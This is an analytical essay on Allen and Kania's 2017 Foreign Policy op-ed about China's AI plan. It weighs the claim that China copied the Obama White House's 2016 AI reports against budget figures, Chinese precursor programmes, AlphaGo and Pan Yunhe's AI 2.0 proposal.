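# Allen and Kania's 2017 essay on China's artificial intelligence plan

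## The American reports of 2016 and the Chinese plan of 2017

Gregory C. Allen and Elsa B. Kania published their essay "China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence" in the magazine *Foreign Policy* on 8 September 2017. Both were then adjunct fellows at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. They argued that a seven-week-old Chinese government plan for artificial intelligence (AI) closely followed three reports that the White House had published in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. But Obama's officials had made recommendations, many of them to an administration that would soon leave office, while China's cabinet issued its plan as an instruction to ministries and provinces.

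### The White House reports

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, led the American work. Its director, John Holdren, also managed the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their research policies. In May 2016 OSTP chartered a subcommittee of the council on machine learning and AI, with members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. OSTP also held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and received 161 replies to its request for public comments.

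The subcommittee's report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October. It surveys the technology and the policy questions it raises, and makes 23 recommendations, most of them for federal agencies. The council expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be decades away, and thought that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

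They made an economic argument for government research funding. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. They expected private companies to drive most of the progress but to spend too little on basic research, because a company that pays for such work cannot keep most of the benefit. They therefore asked the government to put basic and long-term research first and called for a "steady increase" in public and private spending. They gave no figure for the increase, but they cited an analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the country would gain from doubling or tripling research investment across all fields.

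On talent, the American reports mostly recommended studying how to increase the number and diversity of AI researchers, specialists and users. Women then made up 18 percent of computer science graduates. The reports also called for companies to keep the government informed of their progress, and for agencies to release more data that others could use to train AI systems. For products such as cars and drones, they recommended that regulators start with existing rules and consider what any change would cost innovators.

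The National Science and Technology Council treated fairness and safety as related engineering problems, because in both cases developers have to show that a system will not do something they never intended. It recommended that agencies using AI for important decisions about individuals check that the systems worked and were fair, and review the terms of their grants to states and cities with the same aim. It also recommended that universities teach ethics alongside computer science and that professional societies build up a field of AI safety engineering. Its last recommendation was a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

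*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* took a fairly relaxed view of other countries. It recommended that the government monitor foreign progress, especially towards major milestones, for early warning of changes that might affect American policy. It also recommended more exchange with foreign governments and researchers. Its examples of countries with which Washington had already discussed AI were Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, but not China.

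A companion volume on research appeared at the same time, with a covering letter of 13 October: the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Its authors were a separate task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research funding body. Their job was to set priorities for federally funded research, above all where industry was unlikely to invest. They arranged these under seven strategies:

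1. long-term investment in AI research
2. methods for people and AI systems to work together
3. the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. the safety and security of AI systems
5. shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
6. standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. a better understanding of the research workforce

Under the safety heading, the task force asked for research on systems that might one day rewrite their own software, including ways to confine such a system during evaluation and ways for it to learn what its users value. More modestly, it recommended that agencies draw up a joint framework for carrying out the strategies and that someone study the workforce, for which no official data existed. The task force gave no agency a research agenda and left each to work within its own mission and budget.

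China appears in the American documents mainly in two charts in this strategic plan. The task force had searched the Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals, for articles that mentioned "deep learning" or "deep neural network", the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI. The number of these articles had grown six-fold between 2013 and 2015, and the United States no longer led the world, either in all such articles or in those cited at least once. The text beside the charts does not name the new leader, but that October the South China Morning Post reported that China had overtaken the United States in yearly papers on deep learning, and Futurism's *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research* gave China the lead on both measures.

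This is weak evidence of the two countries' strength in AI as a whole. The search covered one branch of the field and included any article that used the phrase, and a single citation is little proof of quality. Conference acceptances reported a few months later are better evidence, because reviewers chose the papers. According to *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, an article in *The Atlantic* in February 2017, researchers in China and in the United States had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted at an AI conference that Americans had long dominated.

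The subcommittee had left the economy to a later study. The White House released that study, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December, after the presidential election. Staff from OSTP, the Council of Economic Advisers and three other White House offices wrote it. In the research they reviewed, estimates of the share of American jobs at risk over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. They declined to make specific predictions because the range was so wide, but they found agreement among researchers that people with low pay and little education were most at risk.

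The Executive Office of the President recommended investing in AI, educating and training Americans for new kinds of work, and supporting workers through the change. Raising federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion would match Germany's spending as a share of the economy and retrain another 2.5 million people a year. The Office also backed wage insurance, which would replace up to half of what displaced workers lose when they take a worse-paid job, along with stronger unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage and stronger unions. It opposed replacing the existing safety net with a universal basic income. It compared American schools with China's, whose pupils were on average two years ahead in mathematics. It described the whole problem as one for "the next Administration and its successors", and most of the money would have had to come from Congress.

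### China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan, often abbreviated AIDP) on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. English readers mostly know it through DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the work of four specialists on Chinese technology policy. One of them, Elsa Kania, later co-wrote the essay.

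The State Council began its case for acting by saying that AI had become "a new focus of international competition" and that the major developed countries were already issuing plans and strategies to secure an advantage. It said AI could also give the economy a new source of growth and help the country cope with an ageing population and environmental limits. Some of its hopes were about political control. It expected systems that could detect changes in what groups of people think and feel to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable.

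The plan was fairly candid about China's position. It listed as strengths the world's second-largest output of scientific papers and patents in AI, a leading position in speech and image recognition, huge quantities of data and a large domestic market. It also acknowledged a lack of major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, weakness in high-end chips, key equipment and software, and a supply of top researchers "far from meeting demand". Much of the rest of the plan aims to close these gaps in three steps.

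| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the world | Level with the most advanced countries | World-leading in some technologies and applications | The world's primary centre of AI innovation |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |
| Law and ethics | First norms and rules in some areas | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks | A more complete body of law and norms |

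At the exchange rate of July 2017, the three targets for the core industry come to roughly $22 billion, $59 billion and $148 billion. They refer to the size of the industry, not government spending, for which the plan gives no total. The State Council also gave no rule for separating the core industry from related industries, which makes the targets hard to check.

The plan divides the work into six main tasks. The longest covers research. It lists eight areas of basic theory, from big data analysis to brain-inspired and quantum computing, and calls for a drive for talent in which universities would open AI institutes and degree courses while the state recruited leading scientists from abroad. Two more tasks cover applications in the economy (factories, farms, logistics, finance) and in society (hospitals, schools, courts, policing). The policing measures include video analysis, biometric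 identification and early-warning systems for public security. Another task covers infrastructure such as 5G networks, shared databases and supercomputers. The plan also includes a new national megaproject for AI research, which the State Council wanted to link with its existing research programmes.

The remaining task is military-civil fusion ("military-civilian integration" in DigiChina's translation), China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military organisations. For AI, this meant regular channels between universities, companies and the defence industry, common technical standards, and technology transfer in both directions. The State Council wanted AI to support military command and decision-making, simulated warfare and defence equipment, and invited civilian researchers to join major defence projects.

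The plan sets targets, but one of its four basic principles is that the market should dominate. Companies choose the technical route and take the lead on product standards, while the government plans, regulates and supports them with measures such as tax relief. The State Council also encouraged foreign companies to open AI research centres in China and Chinese companies to invest abroad.

The plan mostly promised future work on law and ethics. Officials were to study civil and criminal liability for what AI systems do, protect privacy, and make it possible to trace a system's actions and hold someone accountable for them. Rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots would come early, because those uses were closest to the market. Designers of AI products would get a code of conduct, and regulators would supervise algorithms from design to use, with tougher penalties for abuse of data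 and violations of privacy. The plan dealt only briefly with employment, calling for research into how AI changes jobs and skills, a system of lifelong learning, and retraining for people in simple, repetitive work. It had no equivalent of the December report's wage insurance or its case for stronger unions.

China's State Council issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) as an attachment to a notice, Document 35 of 2017, addressed to provincial governments, ministries and the other bodies directly under the Council. In the English version, they are told to "please carefully implement" the plan. It is therefore an administrative instruction to the bureaucracy, not a statute. It sets no legal duties for private companies and names no penalty for officials who miss a target, although it calls for annual and mid-term assessments. The translators at DigiChina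 called it an "aspirational document", which seems fair for the 2030 goals but understates the administrative arrangements behind them. The State Council put a high-level group on science reform in charge of coordination and gave the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to carry the plan out.

A plan like this takes effect through the documents that other bodies write to carry it out. The industry ministry produced a three-year action plan up to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as containing more immediate guidance and some concrete measures of progress. The education ministry wrote another for universities, and states that its specific purpose is to implement the State Council's notice. The English text, *Artificial Intelligence Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*, was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

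China already had a policy on AI before the 2017 plan. The State Council listed a three-year programme of May 2016 among the foundations already in place. The programme, available in English as CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, promoted AI in products such as smart home devices, self-driving cars and robots. The State Council later added goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a set of instructions for an "AI Plus" campaign. These goals are largely about use. One aim is for take-up of applications such as AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 90 percent by 2030.

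## What Allen and Kania argued in September 2017

Allen and Kania both came to AI from the study of national security. Allen had co-written *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for the intelligence agencies' research funding body, according to the author's note in Allen's late 2017 article *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. Kania mainly studied the Chinese military, and in November 2017 CNAS published *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania's long report on the military's plans for AI.

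Kania had also helped to translate the 2017 plan. She wrote the section on China's pursuit of home-grown innovation in the translators' joint commentary, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues). She had already published her own analysis, *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (Kania 2017), eight days after the State Council released the plan. In it, she worried that China would draw on foreign companies, universities and investments for its AI and then pass the results to its armed forces. She did not mention copying. She advised readers to treat China's state-driven industrial policy as distinct from the American approach, and wrote that the United States had "yet to create a national strategy" for AI, despite the research plan of 2016.

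Six weeks later, Kania and Allen credited the Obama administration with a "sensible and ambitious AI policy". The two descriptions are consistent only because the White House reports were mostly recommendations, so "America's own plan" overstates what they were.

### The argument

The essay is an op-ed, as CNAS labelled it on its own website, and it is short on textual detail. Allen and Kania began by saying that the three White House reports shared one conclusion: machine learning, in which systems improve through experience without explicit programming, would transform both the economy and national security. They then went through a checklist of policies that they found on both sides:

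- a large increase in long-term investment in AI research
- collaboration between technology companies and the government
- a pipeline of AI talent
- investment to reduce AI's risks and the disruption it causes

They wrote "Check" after each item. They added that the resemblance extended to "many specific policy details", but they gave no examples at that point and quoted no passage from either government's documents.

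Allen and Kania were cautious at first about where China's policies came from. They wrote that someone who read both sides' documents "would be forgiven for concluding" that the Chinese drafters had the White House reports on their desks. Within a paragraph they called the policies "practically cribbed from the United States", and later they wrote that China was copying America's homework and using "the Obama playbook". They offered no new evidence before making these stronger claims.

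They did not fault China for the copying, because they thought a government should be judged on having the right policies and carrying them out well, rather than on originality. They feared that China would do this better because of its funding, its companies' willingness to work with the military, and its top leaders' commitment. They also thought Chinese companies were closer behind than many in the West assumed. Nearly all the best teams in that year's ImageNet Challenge, an image recognition contest, were Chinese. The Chinese company iFLYTEK placed second in a ranking of reading comprehension systems, ahead of teams from Microsoft and Google. Baidu, the search company, had a 1,300-person AI team and a laboratory in Silicon Valley.

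Allen and Kania also included evidence that counted against their argument. Baidu had lost its chief scientist, Andrew Ng, in March 2017. America's AI workforce was still far larger and more experienced than China's, and American firms such as IBM, Intel and Microsoft made up half of the ten largest employers of AI talent in China. Allen and Kania wrote that China's success in carrying out its plan "remains to be seen".

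They also saw a possible benefit in the copying, if it led to a better understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. Their main example was unemployment. They cited a prediction by Larry Summers, Obama's former chief economic adviser, that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by the middle of the century. They said Beijing clearly understood that automation would probably reduce the demand for labour in many sectors. This goes somewhat beyond the employment passages in DigiChina's translation, where the State Council lists "transformation of employment structures" among AI's possible effects and tells officials to watch the impact on jobs in the near term. Allen and Kania also noted that China's immediate problem was a shortage of workers.

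Finally, Allen and Kania argued that Washington had stopped planning for any of this and was failing to carry out the good policy it had already written. They quoted Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who had said that AI's effects on the workforce were "not even on our radar screen", and they described OSTP as drained of staff.

Allen and Kania made one claim about where the Chinese plan came from and another about which government would act on its plans. The second does not depend on the first. Even if nobody in Beijing had ever read a White House report, the American budget request, the vacancies at OSTP and the Chinese companies' attitude to military work would have been the same. Proof of copying also wouldn't show whether China's ministries could carry out the plan. The argument about execution does require the two governments to want broadly similar things, because otherwise Beijing's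 progress on its own agenda would be a poor measure of Washington's neglect of a different one. But two governments can arrive at similar aims independently, especially aims as broad as the four on the checklist.

The claim that China copied American policy mostly adds rhetorical force. An American reader who might not care about a foreign industrial plan is more likely to mind losing to a policy that Americans wrote first.

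### Research money and staff in Washington

Allen and Kania's most precise evidence of American neglect was a proposed 10 percent cut in funding for AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), "to a mere $175 million". A cut there would matter because NSF's computer science directorate provided about 83 percent of federal funding for basic computer science research at American universities, according to *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for 2018.

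The figure matches one line in NSF's full table of programmes for that request, the line for the Information and Intelligent Systems division. The table below compares the request with what NSF spent in 2016 and 2018. All years are fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| | 2016 actual | 2018 request | 2018 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and Intelligent Systems | $194.8 million | $174.8 million | $210.7 million |
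| Whole computer science directorate | $935.2 million | $838.9 million | $960.8 million |
| All of NSF | $7.49 billion | $6.65 billion | $7.82 billion |

Allen and Kania stated the size of the proposed cut correctly, but a division's budget does not measure spending on AI research. In a document that became public in 2021, NSF put this division's support for AI at $120 million a year. Other parts of the agency also paid for AI research, and NSF's *Summary Tables* give an agency-wide total of $184.5 million for 2018. The administration proposed the same 10.3 percent cut for every division of the directorate and an 11.2 percent cut for NSF as a whole, so it had not singled out AI.

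Congress then rejected the cut. On 23 March 2018, six months after the essay, the president signed a spending act that raised NSF's budget by 3.9 percent over the previous year, according to the agency (2018). The division ended the year with about a fifth more than the administration had requested and 8 percent more than it had spent in 2016.

None of this makes the essay wrong, since Allen and Kania wrote only that the budget "calls for" the reduction. But Congress decides how much to spend, so the figure is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what the country will do. NSF's later budget table shows that the administration again asked for a cut of about 10 percent to the same division in its 2020 request.

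A year after that, the administration that Allen and Kania had accused of neglect changed course and asked for much more money for AI. Vanian (2020), in *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending*, reported a proposal to raise NSF's spending on AI by 70 percent, to more than $830 million, while cutting other science. That sum is not comparable with the $175 million of 2017. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2021 request, gives $465.2 million for 2019, two and a half times the total for 2018, and such a large increase in one year is probably due largely to a broader definition of AI.

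Allen and Kania wrote that more than 70 of OSTP's 100 positions were unfilled, and concluded that the administration had deprived itself of expertise on AI. The count comes only from them, and it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. With that many vacancies nearly eight months into the presidency, OSTP would have had few people to follow up the 2016 recommendations or coordinate the agencies that had helped write them. But the count does not show whether the White House meant to fill the posts later or preferred a smaller office. Much of the government's technical knowledge of AI was also outside OSTP, in agencies such as NSF and the Department of Defense.

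### Chinese spending

Allen and Kania cited China's funding for computer chips as evidence that it would pay for its ambitions. They wrote that the Chinese government announced a 1 trillion RMB ($150 billion) investment fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014 and had made a third of the money available by 2017.

There was no single fund of that size. McKinsey's *Semiconductors in China*, an early account of the policy, said that a national fund and various provincial bodies could invest "up to" 1 trillion RMB in government support over five to ten years. *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors* (2017), a report by Obama's President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published eight months before the essay, similarly refers to $150 billion in "public and state-influenced private funds" over ten years. The national fund raised 138.7 billion RMB in 2014, according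 to Fortune (2024), about a seventh of the headline figure.

The mistake was common. VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) also described the national fund as endowed with $150 billion, then cited an industry estimate that it had secured only about $21 billion by 2017.

Whether a third of the money was available by then depends on the provincial and city funds, and estimates of those vary widely. VerWey's source put them at more than $80 billion in 2017. I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China* gave a similar figure of 514.5 billion RMB for June of that year. Adding the national fund to either figure gives about two thirds of the goal, which would mean Allen and Kania were too cautious. But the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) counted only $25 billion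 in announced local funds, which together with the national fund's first round makes a little under a third. Announced totals are also a poor guide to spending. I-Connect007 reported that the national fund had promised 100.3 billion RMB but invested only 65.3 billion when it was already raising its second round.

By any of these counts China was spending heavily, which was Allen and Kania's point. But their example has since become weaker evidence that China was executing its plans well. VerWey concluded in 2019 that China's chip strategy would probably miss its aims. The national fund raised another 204.1 billion RMB in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Fortune described the results of the earlier efforts as mixed, with successful companies alongside failures and corruption scandals. In March 2026, Caixin Global's *China's Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* put Chinese-owned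 contract chipmakers' share of world capacity at under 12 percent and Chinese memory makers' share at under 6 percent. By then Beijing was pledging new funding, possibly up to a trillion RMB.

PCAST had advised against matching China's subsidies. It wanted the United States to build on its own strengths and "win the race by running faster", partly by funding basic research. That advice fits Allen and Kania's complaint about the NSF budget better than their admiration for the size of China's investment funds.

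Allen and Kania then turned from chips to AI itself, writing that the 2017 plan "foreshadows massive increases in funding" for research. The State Council's instructions on money are more modest. It first tells officials to make full use of existing finances and facilities. The heading on funding describes a system "guided by the financial administration and dominated by the market", and the text lists angel investors, venture capital and partnerships between the state and private investors. The State Council did promise stronger public funding for basic research, along with the new national megaproject, so it was fair to expect an increase. Kania had already predicted "extensive government funding" in July. But "massive" was a forecast, and the plan's section on resources gives no figure for the increase.

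Other early readers of the plan were more guarded. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, found it stronger on vision and ambition than on concrete details. Rogier Creemers, one of Kania's fellow translators, called it a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". He compared Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid, in which whatever is poured into the top glass runs down to the glasses below. This comparison implies that the money would appear in the later budgets of ministries and provinces.

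### Companies and military work

Allen and Kania expected some readers to answer their worries about public money by saying that American companies led the world in AI whatever the government spent. They replied that corporate leadership might be enough for health care but not for defence, because the companies with the best AI were often unwilling to work on national security. When Google bought DeepMind, then arguably the world's leading AI laboratory, DeepMind made it a condition that Google would not use its research for military purposes or government surveillance. When Google bought a leading developer of military robots, it announced that the firm would take no more military contracts. Allen and Kania added that Google was "far more cooperative" with the national security community than most technology companies.

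In Allen and Kania's view, Chinese companies had fewer such scruples, and the state had many ways to reward cooperation under military-civil fusion. Tsinghua University had announced a laboratory for military-civil fusion that summer. Baidu was leading a new national laboratory for deep learning, whose partners included Beihang University, a centre of research on military aircraft and autonomous systems.

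Allen and Kania used different kinds of evidence for the two countries. For the United States, they cited two decisions about military work, both involving Google. For China, they cited research partnerships and a government policy, which show what the state wanted and which institutions had joined in, but not that Baidu had supplied the armed forces with anything. The State Council's language on the subject is also softer than the essay might suggest, since it does not order companies to take part.

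Still, the state's intention was serious. Kania had pointed out in July that Xi Jinping led the commission on military-civil fusion, which the leadership had set up early that year. The Pentagon had its own programme for military AI and was seeking Silicon Valley's help, but Defense Secretary James Mattis acknowledged that the Pentagon was having difficulty. In 2017 it was reasonable to think that China's armed forces would have easier access to their country's best civilian AI.

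The essay's argument was weakest where it assumed that American companies would stay reluctant to work with the military. DeepMind's condition and Google's announcement were company policies, which managers can revise when the market or the politics changes. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each for work on AI to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, the source of both of Allen and Kania's examples.

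## Whether China's plan was copied from the American reports

The charge of copying could mean that the Chinese drafters took policies from the White House reports that they would not otherwise have adopted. A weaker version is that the reports prompted China's leaders to order a plan, which Chinese officials then filled with their own ideas. Both governments may also have been responding separately to the same advances in machine learning. Evidence of copying should appear in the text, as shared wording or the same unusual measures, while evidence of prompting would be mainly in the timing and in the reasons Chinese officials gave for acting.

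When the plan came out, seven weeks before Allen and Kania's essay, Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) had already compared it with the Obama administration's 58-page paper from the previous autumn.

### The four shared policies

The table below compares the four policies against the essay's checklist. The last column covers the "Internet+" AI programme, which four Chinese agencies issued in May 2016, five months before the first White House report.

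| | White House reports, October to December 2016 | China's plan, July 2017 | China's "Internet+" AI programme, May 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Basic and long-term research first; a "steady increase" with no figure | More public money for basic research; a national megaproject; private capital | Several central government funds; venture capital and corporate bonds |
| Companies and government | Companies keep officials informed; agencies release data | Companies lead new research bases; regular channels to the defence industry | Joint research and shared platforms for companies, universities and the state |
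| Talent | Studies of how to increase the number and diversity of specialists | AI institutes and degrees; recruitment of leading scientists from abroad | Better university courses; training bases; recruitment of top researchers |
| Risks and disruption | Checks on safety and fairness; job training and wage insurance | Laws, ethical norms and safety assessment; retraining | Standards for privacy and cybersecurity; nothing on ethics or jobs |

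All four policies appear in both countries' documents, as Allen and Kania wrote, but the first three are so general that almost any government with an AI strategy would include them. Canada's federal budget of March 2017, for example, provided C$125 million for a national AI strategy to train and attract researchers. The money was also meant to strengthen the research centres in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, partly so that companies would invest there. The strategy included work on AI's economic, ethical and legal implications, although it had no programme for displaced workers like the one in the White House's December report.

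Canada is an imperfect control because its officials could also have read the American reports. The Chinese programme of May 2016 is a better one because it predates them. In CSET's translation, the programme already covers public funding for AI, cooperation between companies and research institutes, and the training and recruitment of specialists. The presence of these three policies in the 2017 plan is therefore very weak evidence of copying.

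Both governments addressed public funding and talent, but they had different policies in mind. Washington wanted public money to fill a gap in basic research, while the State Council also wanted it to attract private investors. On talent, the State Council went well beyond the studies that the White House proposed. It named the "Thousand Talents" programme as a way to recruit scientists from abroad, and it wanted AI courses in primary and secondary schools.

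Each of the seven strategies in the American research plan has at least a rough counterpart in the Chinese one, which makes a better case for copying. But much of this, too, was in China's policy before October 2016. The May programme includes basic research on deep learning and brain-inspired computing, open data for training and testing AI systems, technical standards, and workforce training. It also includes new forms of interaction between people and computers, although the 2017 plan goes much further on this.

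The resemblance is harder to dismiss on ethics, safety and employment, and if the Chinese drafters took anything substantial from the White House, it was probably there. The May programme has no section on these subjects. The White House then published three reports that covered them at length, and the next major Chinese plan dealt with them too. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council asks for research on the "legal, ethical, and social issues related to AI", which is close to the subject of the third American strategy. It also asks for methods of testing AI systems and for attention to how uncertain, complex and interpretable they are.

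The plan's drafters could have found these ideas elsewhere, however. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a 2017 book by the research institute of the internet company Tencent. The book discussed in detail the Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers and others had drawn up at a conference in California. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate a report on ethical design from the IEEE, an international engineering association. Ding's examples are evidence that Chinese specialists followed foreign debate beyond Washington, though not of what the plan's drafters had read. The Communist Party also had its own reason to worry about unemployment. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a Wilson Center brief published the month before the plan, noted that automation could displace workers and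 lead to the kind of unrest the Party tries to avoid.

### What only one side has

The two countries' documents differ most where their political aims differ. The 2017 plan sets dated targets for the size of the AI industry, and the American reports set none. Such targets are common in Chinese planning. The May 2016 programme set a target of a market worth hundreds of billions of RMB by 2018, and an April 2016 robotics plan set one of 100,000 Chinese-made industrial robots a year by 2020.

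Military-civil fusion has no real American counterpart either. The State Council wanted civilian and military researchers to share their platforms, which the White House reports did not propose.

The Chinese plan's proposals for "social governance" are even further from anything in the White House reports. Besides the policing measures, the State Council wanted AI to help officials assess policies, forecast public demands and warn of risks. It also proposed combining AI with blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, in a new social credit system.

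The Chinese plan lacks the American fairness checks on AI used in decisions about individuals, even though the State Council wanted courts to use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases. The American policy on autonomous weapons was to be consistent with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, while the State Council set no legal limits on the military uses it encouraged.

These differences do not rule out copying, since a government can take only the parts of a foreign policy that it likes. But they make "America's own plan" a poor description of China's plan, because someone who knew only the White House reports could not have predicted the industrial targets, the military provisions or the surveillance.

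### What the drafters took from Chinese documents

The passages in the 2017 plan that look copied come from the Chinese programme of May 2016. In that programme, the agencies promised to support public security demonstrations using AI in suitable communities or cities, and to upgrade the security equipment in key public areas. The State Council's plan includes both measures, in adjacent sentences and nearly the same terms. Both documents also propose "AI public patent pools", encourage makers of smart home products to try new service models, and list angel investors, venture capital, start-up funds and the capital markets as sources of money. Different translators produced the two English versions, so translation is unlikely to explain the similarity. The plan resembles the American reports much more loosely, mostly in the topics they cover.

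Chinese officials had been building up to such a plan for years. According to He, significant policy support for AI dates back to February 2006, when the State Council put smart sensors, smart robots and virtual reality among the technologies it wanted to develop by 2020. In 2012 the science ministry issued a five-year plan for smart manufacturing. From this record, He predicted that the coming national plan would favour manufacturing, transport, education, health care, home services and public security. All six are in the plan. A forecast based on Chinese policy alone was therefore a good guide to where China would apply AI, although He did not predict the section on ethics.

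The earlier programme had also been more optimistic. Its drafters hoped to bring China level with the rest of the world in AI by 2018. The State Council moved that goal to 2020 and added two more stages, ending in world leadership. The earlier documents do not explain the longer horizon or the much larger ambition.

### AlphaGo

Part of the explanation is probably AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go in March 2016. Many experts had expected computers to need another decade to master the ancient Chinese game. According to a July 2017 Quartz report, two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times that AlphaGo's victories had played a role in the plan. According to Ding, they called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and said it made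 officials reconsider their AI strategy at once.

The newspaper did not name the professors, so it is hard to judge how much they knew about the decision. But other evidence suggests that Chinese institutions took the match seriously. That August, a body under China's Central Military Commission published an article arguing that AlphaGo had shown AI's potential for combat command. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That match came too late to be the reason for the plan, because the science minister, Wan Gang, had announced in March that a plan was coming.

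AlphaGo can explain why Chinese leaders felt some urgency seven months before the White House published any report, but not what they put in the plan.

### AI 2.0

The research agenda came largely from Chinese engineers. Pan Yunhe was a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. In late 2016 his paper *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan 2016) argued that the internet, sensors and big data had brought the field to a new stage and that China should plan for it as soon as possible. Pan defined AI 2.0 as a "new generation of AI", the phrase the State Council later used in the title of its 2017 plan. He recommended five directions for research, which match the first five of the plan's eight areas of basic theory.

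| Pan's research directions, 2016 | Areas of basic theory in the 2017 plan |
|---|---|
| Big-data-based intelligence | Big data intelligence |
| Internet crowd intelligence | Swarm intelligence |
| Cross-media intelligence | Cross-media sensing and computing |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence |
| Autonomous-intelligent systems | Autonomous coordination, control and decision-making |

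"Crowd" and "swarm" are two translations of much the same idea, in which large numbers of people and machines solve problems together over the internet. The State Council also named all five directions in its goals for 2020 and made them central to the new megaproject. The three remaining areas are advanced machine learning, quantum computing and brain-inspired computing, which was already in the May 2016 programme.

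The prominence of cross-media intelligence in the national plan suggests that the Academy of Engineering was the source. The term means combining text, images, sound and video so that a machine can reason across them, and Pan credited the concept to Chinese scientists, citing a 2008 paper he co-wrote. Machine learning and robotics are weaker evidence of the plan's origin, because every government was interested in them.

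Pan's 27 references include no White House report. He could have cited one, since he consulted at least one of his sources on 10 December 2016, two months after the first two reports came out. He may still have read them, and a paper about research directions had no great need to cite American policy. Pan did pay close attention to American technology. His examples include Google, Microsoft and IBM, and he presented AlphaGo as a leading case of turning big data into knowledge.

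Kania knew about this Chinese origin. In the translators' joint commentary, published five weeks before the essay, she described the plan's research programme as an "AI 2.0 agenda" and listed the same technologies. Neither she nor her three colleagues mentioned the White House reports there.

### The case for American influence

The timing gives some support to the idea that the American reports prompted China's plan. In July 2016 the Chinese government announced fifteen science megaprojects for the period to 2030, and AI was not one of them. It added the Academy of Engineering's AI 2.0 proposal as the sixteenth in February 2017, according to Ding. The three White House reports came out between those dates. But Pan's paper also appeared in those months, and a proposal of that size takes time to pass through a bureaucracy, so the officials may have been acting on work that started earlier.

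The State Council said it acted because other developed countries were issuing AI strategies. That is better evidence than the dates that the American reports prompted China's plan, but the State Council named no country. The United States was an obvious example, though Ding found that Chinese experts and decision-makers also followed the strategies of Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. He thought they used American strategy in particular as a reference point, possibly because China saw AI partly as a contest with the United States, or because the United States could influence China's approach.

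Allen later found evidence of how American ideas might have reached the drafters. He made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reported that Chinese government organisations "routinely translate, disseminate, and analyze" American government and think tank reports on AI. He cited, for example, a September 2018 white paper in which a Chinese government think tank summarised a study he had co-written.

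This makes it likely that someone involved in the 2017 plan had read the White House reports. The reports were public and came from the leading country in the field, and the plan's drafters and advisers included people from universities, companies, the diplomatic service and the security establishment. But Allen's examples date from after the plan, and reading a report does not mean adopting its policies. He identified no provision that the drafters had taken from an American document.

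### The domestic explanations

Specialists in Chinese politics who read the plan in the summer of 2017 explained it without reference to the US government. Creemers traced it to what Chinese planners call the "dominant contradiction" of the period, then between the country's material needs and its lagging productivity. On this reading, AI was a new way to pursue existing goals, such as controlling health care costs for an ageing population and improving transport in big cities. Creemers thought some passages were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy.

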